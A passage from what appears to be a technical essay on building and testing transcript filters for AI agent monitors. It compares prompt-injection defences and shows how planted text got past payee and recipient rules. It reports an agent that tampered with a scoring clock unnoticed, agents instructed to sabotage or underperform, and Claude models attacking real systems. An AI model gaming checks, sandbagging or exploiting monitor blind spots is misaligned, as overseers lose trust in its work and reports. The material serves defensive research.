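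On the original records, the rule was more precise than one that flagged every kind of financial action without an approval. It raised false alarms in 24% of harmless banking runs instead of 44%, but it also flagged fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. The false alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs, though false alarms also fell in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models.

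The rule recognised account data by its format, and other text can have the same format. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line with the attacker's account to text the agent had read, the rule accepted the payee in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients accepted addresses only from tool results, but it still failed in 99% of 203 runs, because tool results can contain planted text too.

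They repaired both rules by matching each result to a request. A payee $p$ now counts as known only if the agent earlier issued a lookup $t$ and $p$ appeared in the answer to $t$. None of the planted lines worked against the repaired rules, and the numbers of attacks detected and harmless runs flagged did not change. The repair would not stop an attacker who can forge a lookup or who controls the tool that answers it.

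A filter that uses a trace as evidence needs to check the trace's integrity. For example, a test log in the `clean.sh` session might contain the line `BUILD_DIR=/srv/build` from a sample configuration. If the filter treated that line as the current setting, it would show the monitor the wrong directory, even with no attacker involved. The filter should accept the value of `BUILD_DIR` only from a recorded read or write of `build.env`.

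### Comparing two graphs

A language model that builds a dependence graph, such as AgentArmor's, faces the same risk. Planted text in the results it reads could cause it to infer the wrong edges, and a filter that followed those edges could drop the wrong steps.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, accept that the graph builder may be misled and compare its graph with one built separately. Their system, AuthGraph, has three parts:

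1. A planner reads only the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a graph of the expected calls and specifies which tools may supply each important argument.
2. A builder reads the agent's record, including the untrusted text, and makes a graph of what the agent did.
3. A checker compares the calls in the two graphs and looks for each argument in the original output of the permitted tools.

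Suppose a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel. The planner specifies that the flight code must come from the flight search. If the agent takes a code from a hotel listing, the checker doesn't find it in the flight results and blocks the booking. Because the checker searches the original output, a misleading summary by the builder can't make the code look legitimate. However, the checker takes its list of calls from the builder's graph. This risk seems avoidable, since the harness has its own list.

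With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while completed tasks fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, successful attacks fell from 39% to 2% and completed tasks from 53% to 51%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, completed tasks on AgentDyn fell further, from 50% to 37%. Without the check on where arguments came from, 18% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The full system raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens.

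Wang and colleagues state four limits:

- If an attacker corrupts the flight search itself, a false code comes from the permitted source and passes the check.
- The builder can attribute a value to the wrong source, which can cause misses or false alarms.
- The system doesn't follow information from one agent to another.
- Some tasks can't be planned in advance, such as replying to whichever emails turn out to be urgent. The planner then has to read the emails, so its graph is no longer independent of them. A list of permitted tools limits the possible damage, but an attacker may still misuse a tool on the list.

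The checker can also be exposed to hostile text. When it can't find an exact match, it uses a language model to compare the argument with the untrusted output.

A filter could use the planner's graph as a minimum for the view. If the graph lists the flight search as the source of an argument, the filter would always include the matching part of the flight results, even if the builder's graph had no edge to them. This wouldn't be enough for `clean.sh`. The planner builds its graph from the user's request and a list of tools, which wouldn't show that the script reads `BUILD_DIR`, so the filter would still need the harness's record of files.

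### What information-flow control guarantees

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and has ordinary code enforce rules about where the data may go, so it doesn't rely on a monitor to recognise a dangerous action. An integrity label shows whether a value is trusted, and a confidentiality label shows who may read it. A value computed from several inputs is only as trusted as the least trusted input, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result.

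FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, applies these rules to agents. A basic version labels the agent's whole context untrusted once the agent reads an untrusted email, and then blocks consequential actions such as payments. FIDES avoids some of these blocks by storing untrusted text in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model extract an answer from it.

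FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It prevents tool calls from passing secret data to the wrong reader, but an observer could still infer secrets from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the agent emails Alice only when a confidential report shows a loss, the email reveals the loss even if its text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

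*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information passes from a piece of text to a language model's output and intervening only when the amount is large. FIDES has a simpler limit. A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted email carries at most one bit, so a policy can let the agent act on it. That is sensible for many tasks, but one bit can cause a loss if the question is whether a backup has finished.

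### What the guarantee costs

With its rules enforced, FIDES allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, once Costa and colleagues had excluded three that the benchmark had misjudged. The agent without a defence allowed 152. The rules also prevented legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
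|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic labels, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes with variables, and a stronger model, o1, made fewer of them. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

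CaMeL, another such system, has one model turn the user's request into a program before any untrusted text arrives. A separate model reads the untrusted text but can't change the program. In tests by Wang and colleagues with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded against CaMeL on either AgentDojo or AgentDyn. CaMeL completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 79% for the undefended agent, but none of the AgentDyn tasks. Wang and colleagues were testing a competing system, but Sequeira and colleagues cite the same 0% completion rate from the AgentDyn paper.

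*SPA* also plans before reading any tool results, and it covers both explicit and implicit flows within the plan. No AgentDojo attack succeeded with its label checks on, but the checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. In its multi-request test, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted results to actions requiring trusted input, as many legitimate tasks do.

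*APPA* (2026) tries to reduce this drawback by helping the agent recover from a block. It also lets the agent inspect untrusted data in a separate context, so that the main context stays trusted. Neither measure resolves the conflict when the task requires an important action based on a stranger's data. The designer then has to permit an exception or ask a person.

Correct labels can also fail to reveal a mistake. Costa and colleagues note that models make harmful errors even when all their data is trusted. In the `clean.sh` session, the user and the agent's edit are both trusted. If the harness also labels the test logs as trusted, a basic integrity rule allows the script to delete the releases. If it labels them untrusted, the rule blocks the script, but it would also have blocked one that deleted the correct directory.

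## Testing a filter before and after release

When a monitor approves a dangerous action, either the filter removed the evidence or the monitor had the evidence and misjudged it. A stronger monitor can't fix the first problem, because the decisive step is missing from its input, and giving the monitor more input may not fix the second. It therefore makes sense to test the filter alone before testing it with the monitor.

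### What the filter kept

Annotators have to list what each dangerous action in the test set depends on. For `clean.sh` at step 41, that is the user's exception for releases, the current value of `BUILD_DIR` and the script's text. Each item should be a fact with every source for it, because a filter that rereads `build.env` has the value even if it drops step 3. The list should also note text that misleads on its own, such as step 2 without step 3. Annotators need the files as well as the transcript, and they shouldn't see the filter's output before writing the list, or they may assume that whatever it kept is enough.

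Let $D_j$ be the items that action $j$ depends on and $V_j$ the items that its view supplies. For $N$ actions, the designer can report two measures:

$$\text{items kept} = \frac{\sum_j |D_j \cap V_j|}{\sum_j |D_j|}, \qquad \text{complete views} = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ with } D_j \subseteq V_j}{N}.$$

A filter can keep most of the items a monitor needs and still leave many views incomplete. If an action needs five items and the filter keeps each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it keeps all five with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so about 23% of the views lack at least one item. Real losses are probably not independent. Over 100 such actions, a filter that keeps 95% of the items loses 25 out of 500. Those losses could affect as few as five views or as many as 25, which is 5% to 25% of the total.

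### Which decisions change

The next test runs the same monitor, with the same instructions, on the full transcript and on the filtered view of each case. The designer should count the changed verdicts in each direction, because totals can hide them. Suppose the monitor misses 30 of 300 dangerous actions with each view. The filter may have changed no verdicts, or it may have caused 12 new misses and corrected 12 old ones.

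Anthropic's study of paid testers shows how much a paired count adds by comparing the testers' and auto mode's decisions on the same commands. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The totals alone couldn't rule out that the testers had refused all 116, but the paired count shows that they refused only 6. Auto mode also blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

A language model can give different verdicts on identical text, so some verdicts change by chance. Running the full view twice shows how many change without any filter. If 12 verdicts on dangerous actions change and the filter makes no difference on average, each change is equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, and a split of 9 to 3 or worse, in either direction, occurs about 15% of the time. Nine new misses against 3 new catches is therefore weak evidence that the filter does harm overall. The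 designer should still read all 9, because any miss explained by a dropped step is a fault in the filter, whatever its average effect.

It also helps to include a control view of the same length made of randomly chosen steps, much as Zhao compared recorded edges with rewired ones. If the monitor does as well on random steps as on the filtered ones, the gain came from shortening the text, not from how the steps were selected.

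### Why agreement isn't enough

Testing a filter requires labels even if the monitor nearly always reaches the same verdict with and without it. Most actions are harmless, so agreement can be high even when the filter is bad. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it saw. If a bad filter had led the reviewer to approve all 720, 99% of its verdicts would still have been the same.

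The verdict on the full view may also be wrong. The full `clean.sh` transcript doesn't contain the script, so a monitor might approve the deletion whether it sees the full transcript or a filtered view. The two verdicts would agree even though the releases were deleted. If a better filter fetched the script and the monitor then blocked the deletion, the test would count that as a disagreement.

METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled agent transcripts from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a mistake of this kind. An agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock used by the scoring script, so that the program always appeared to run a thousand times faster. A comment in the agent's code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

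More text can even cause the error. Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises tested several monitors on the recorded transcripts. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the whole environment was simulated. Copies of the agent's model that saw single tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. These copies were not monitors, but the result is a good reason not to treat a monitor's verdict on the full transcript as the truth.

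The correct verdict has to come from another source. The designer can determine an action's effects by running it on a copy of the machine and recording what it destroys. People have to judge whether the action was authorised, and the test results should show how often they disagreed.

### Pairs that differ in one early step

A monitor can block a dangerous action without detecting what makes it dangerous, for example by blocking every unfamiliar script. Paired cases expose this. In both versions of the `clean.sh` session from the accuracy calculation, the proposed command is `./clean.sh`, but step 3 points `BUILD_DIR` at `/srv/releases` in one and at a harmless scratch directory in the other. The monitor passes only if it blocks the dangerous version and approves the harmless one.

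If the monitor has the same probability $q$ of blocking each version and the two verdicts are independent, it passes a pair with probability $q(1-q)$. This is at most 25%, and it is zero for a monitor that always blocks or always approves.

The designer can also use pairs to test the filter without a monitor, by filtering both versions and comparing the results. If the filtered texts are identical, no monitor can tell the dangerous version from the harmless one. Ordinary code can check thousands of pairs this way. OpenAI's original filter, which dropped step 3, would fail on this pair unless one of the logs it kept showed the path.

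Changing step 3 but not the 36 test logs could leave an accidental clue, because the logs would still print the old path and contradict the edit. Rerunning the recorded commands after the change is safer, since the later text then differs only where the edit affected it. The designer should also vary the distance between the edit and the deletion, and use a folder link instead of a setting in some pairs. A third version, in which the agent restores the old path at step 20, catches filters that keep the edit but drop its reversal.

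A looser method matches whole transcripts by task. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes 550 harmless runs by Claude Opus 4.5, the model that generated the benchmark's attacks, on the same 116 tasks. The harmless runs and the attacks are spread over the tasks in the same proportions, so a monitor can't tell them apart by task alone. The harmless runs are useful for measuring false alarms, but matching by task doesn't isolate a single step as the `clean.sh` pair does.

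### Deleting text to see what a verdict rests on

If a monitor blocks `./clean.sh`, the designer can remove parts of the view and see when the verdict changes. Delta debugging is a systematic way to do this. It comes from software testing, where a program crashes on a long input and someone wants the short part that causes the crash. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives this procedure:

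1. Split the input into two parts and test each. If one still causes the crash, start again with that part.
2. If neither does, split the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, and then test the input with each part removed.
3. If the crash persists without a part, discard that part and continue with the rest.
4. Stop when each part is a single item and removing any one of them prevents the crash.

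Zeller tried the procedure on a web browser that crashed while printing a page. It reduced the user's 95 actions to 3 in 82 tests, then reduced the page from 896 lines to one in another 57. A smaller result may exist, because the browser might still crash if two of the remaining items were removed together. The procedure needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ items, or 1,720 for forty steps, but it usually needs far fewer.

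When the procedure is applied to a monitor, each test checks for a block instead of a crash. The reduced view for `clean.sh` should contain the command, the user's request, the script and the edit at step 3. If the edit is missing and the view instead contains a stray log line that mentions releases, the monitor was right by luck. Because verdicts vary, each test should run the monitor several times. The designer can treat a mixed result as unresolved, which the procedure allows.

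A monitor may block a shortened input for a different reason than it blocked the original. For example, a monitor that sees only `./clean.sh` may block it because it can't tell what the script does. The test should therefore count a block only if the monitor's stated reason is the loss of `/srv/releases`. Zeller had a similar problem, because a shortened input sometimes caused a different crash from the original one. He repeated the tests on six programs and counted a crash only if it happened at the same place in the program, which made the reduced inputs longer for three of them.

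Zeller's more general algorithm starts with one input that works and one that fails, and narrows the difference between them. On part of the same browser problem, it took 7 tests, while plain reduction took 26. A designer can use it when the monitor blocks an action after seeing the full view but approves it after seeing the filtered one. The algorithm finds a small piece of omitted text that reverses the verdict, and the filter usually should have kept that text.

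Removing each entry alone, and then putting it back, is cheaper but can mislead. Binkley, Gold and colleagues, in *ORBS* (2014), give an example in which `a` and `b` both start at 0:

```
1  a = 1
2  b = 1
3  x = 5 / (a + b)
4  y = 1 if x > 0, otherwise 2
```

Deleting either line 1 or line 2 alone leaves `y` at 1, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. A method that tests lines one at a time marks both as unnecessary, and in 26 of 37 comparisons it produced a slice that gave the wrong values or didn't compile. *AGORA*'s deletion test has the same weakness when a transcript contains the same information twice.

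Observation-based slicing (ORBS) avoids this by making each successful deletion permanent before it tries the next. It deletes up to three neighbouring lines from a program, rebuilds and runs it, and compares the values at the slicing criterion with the original ones. If they match, it keeps the deletion. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more. ORBS needs no dependence graph, so it works on programs written in several languages and on programs with parts available only as compiled code. But it is slow. Slicing two files of the shell `bash`, totalling 10,804 lines, took 42,793 compilations and almost six hours on an ordinary computer. In the comparison on smaller programs, versions based on delta debugging took roughly ten times as long as ORBS.

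A designer can use the same idea to check the lists of needed items. The harness replays the session's recorded commands on a copy of the machine, leaving one out, and tracks which files the script deletes. Without step 3, `clean.sh` deletes `/srv/build` but not the releases, so step 3 belongs on the list. The test finds causes of the effect because it replays the commands and not the agent's decisions.

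The replay should add items to the list but never remove them, because an item that has no effect in the replay may still matter to the monitor. For example, leaving out the user's request changes nothing on the disk, but the monitor needs that request to judge authorisation. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2015), in *ORBS and the limits of static slicing*, note that observing runs can only under-approximate the true slice, since a line may matter in a run that nobody tried. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, warn that the environment can also lead to unintuitive slices.

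### How many cases a claim needs

Dangerous actions are scarce, so miss rates tend to come from small samples. Anthropic's 17% on 52 overeager actions corresponds to about 9 misses. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent cases, a common 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

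With 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%, so a designer who compared two filters on those 52 actions could easily pick the worse one. The false alarm rate, 0.4% of 10,000 real calls, has an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%.

Seeing no misses at all doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is close to $3/n$. With no losses in 300 trials, the rate could still be about 1%. Turning the calculation round gives the number of trials that a stated limit needs:

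| Limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence | Trials if none is missed | Trials if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The trials have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario usually aren't. The 720 failed attacks in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode came from only 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, they would limit the success rate to about 0.4%. But if attacks in a given scenario tend to work either every time or never, the result only limits the share of such scenarios where they would work to about 4%. Similarly, 300 variations of the `clean.sh` session test one kind of dependence thoroughly but provide little evidence about the others.

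### Where labelled transcripts come from

*MALT* has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models doing software and research tasks, and METR has published 7,179 of them. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts and found troubling behaviour in 1,676. Most of those came from agents that METR had instructed to underperform or sabotage their work. Only 103 runs show an agent cheating on a task unprompted.

METR presumes that another 8,229 runs are harmless and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If all the mislabelled runs contain some bad behaviour, a perfect monitor would correctly flag nearly 500 runs but appear to have a 6% false alarm rate. To avoid this, METR reports monitor results only on the reviewed runs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors missed 13% of the cheating and 22% of the deliberate underperformance.

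METR also compared monitoring with and without the agent's written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to catching cheating, which tends to leave traces in the code, but it made deliberate underperformance harder to catch. The cheating result is weak evidence because few of the cheating runs had visible reasoning. The comparison fits the idea that the text a filter can drop depends on what the monitor has to judge.

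The collection labels whole runs but not the steps on which an action depends, so a designer would have to label those steps to test a filter. The instructed runs may also be unrealistically obvious. METR had a model edit the agents' reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction, and cautions that monitors may do worse against subtler behaviour.

A designer's own incident log is a smaller but more relevant source of test cases. Anthropic reran its monitors on three of its recorded incidents and found that auto mode would have blocked two. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming among the company's tests. An incident can be reused to test a filter only if the harness saved the files and settings as they were at the time, because the transcript alone may not contain the script that the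 agent ran.

### Reporting the whole chain

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about monitors that review their internal agents after the fact. The paper objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. The two numbers can differ because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had independently flagged, but this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

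GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks for synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, because the other figures mean little otherwise.

The objection applies to before-action monitors too. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions reach the monitor and the rest are exempt. The filter gives the monitor a complete view of 90% of the actions that reach it, and the monitor blocks 90% of the actions it sees completely and none of the others. The system then stops only 73% of dangerous actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A published result should give this overall rate along with the three rates that produce it.

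### Checks after release

A designer can first run the filtered monitor in the background while the existing monitor still makes the decisions. After release, the most important check is to have a reviewer judge a random sample of approved actions using the full transcript and the saved files. Reviewing only blocked actions would never reveal a miss. Even if reviewers find no misses among 3,000 random approvals, the true miss rate could still be 0.1%, or 100 in every 100,000 approvals.

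Reviewers use their time better if they sample more heavily from actions that can't be undone. They might check one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate the overall miss rate, they then count each miss as ten if the action can't be undone and as a thousand otherwise.

An audit can also miss transcripts before anyone reads them. In its first search for security incidents, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and scanned about 141,000. The search missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company noticed only when it assembled material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second scan found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but a method that finds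 only about half of such incidents could also have found all four. An audit of a filter should draw its sample from the harness's complete list of actions, never from the filter's output.

The designer should rerun the stored tests whenever the agent, the monitor, the harness or a tool changes. A new tool may write to places that the harness doesn't record, so the dependence graph loses edges without any error message. A new agent may combine ten commands into one script where the old agent ran them separately. Stored cases also become a weaker test once people have tuned the filter on them, so each round needs some new ones.

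It is easier to withdraw a filter if the designer has set the criteria before release. Reasonable ones are:

- an irreversible loss that the monitor approved because the filter had dropped a needed item;
- a share of complete views, in the latest audit, below the level required for release;
- a rise in the number of commands whose effects the harness can't record;
- a failure on any stored incident that the filter used to pass.

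The designer might withdraw the filter only for the affected type of action. The monitor would then see the full transcript and the files the action will read. If these don't fit in the monitor's context, a person would review the action instead.

### Choosing between two filters

Suppose a company reviews 100,000 actions a month with Claude Fable 5.2, too far apart for caching to help. Filter A keeps the user's messages and recent steps. Filter B follows recorded dependences and produces longer views. The company tests both on 600 dangerous actions from separate sessions, all irreversible, and on 2,000 harmless ones. These invented results count only the cost of reading the views:

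| | Full transcript and files | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view, in tokens | 60,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per month | $48,000 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| Complete views | 600 | 492 | 588 |
| Misses | 60 | 66 | 55 |
| New misses compared with the full view | – | 12 | 1 |
| False alarms | 18 | 20 | 16 |

Before the test, the company decided to accept a filter only if it could be 95% confident that the filter causes new misses on at most 1% of dangerous actions. Filter B caused one new miss in 600 dangerous actions, which gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, so it passes. Filter A caused 12, which gives an interval from 1.1% to 3.5%, so it fails, even though its total of 66 misses is close to the full view's 60. The differences in false alarms are small enough to be due to chance.

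The company could still ask whether B is worth another $2,400 a month. If 50 of the month's actions are dangerous, A would miss about 5.5 of them and B about 4.6. The company would then pay roughly $2,600 for each loss that B prevents. That is probably less than the cost of rebuilding a directory of releases, but a company with cheap, reliable backups might decide B isn't worth it.

The company can save money by using B only for actions that can't be undone. If these make up 10,000 of the 100,000 reviews, the monthly cost is $1,840, only $240 more than using A for everything, and the company pays about $260 for each loss it prevents. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. The name `./clean.sh` doesn't show whether the script deletes anything, so the harness should send every script to B unless it has read the script and found only changes that it can reverse.
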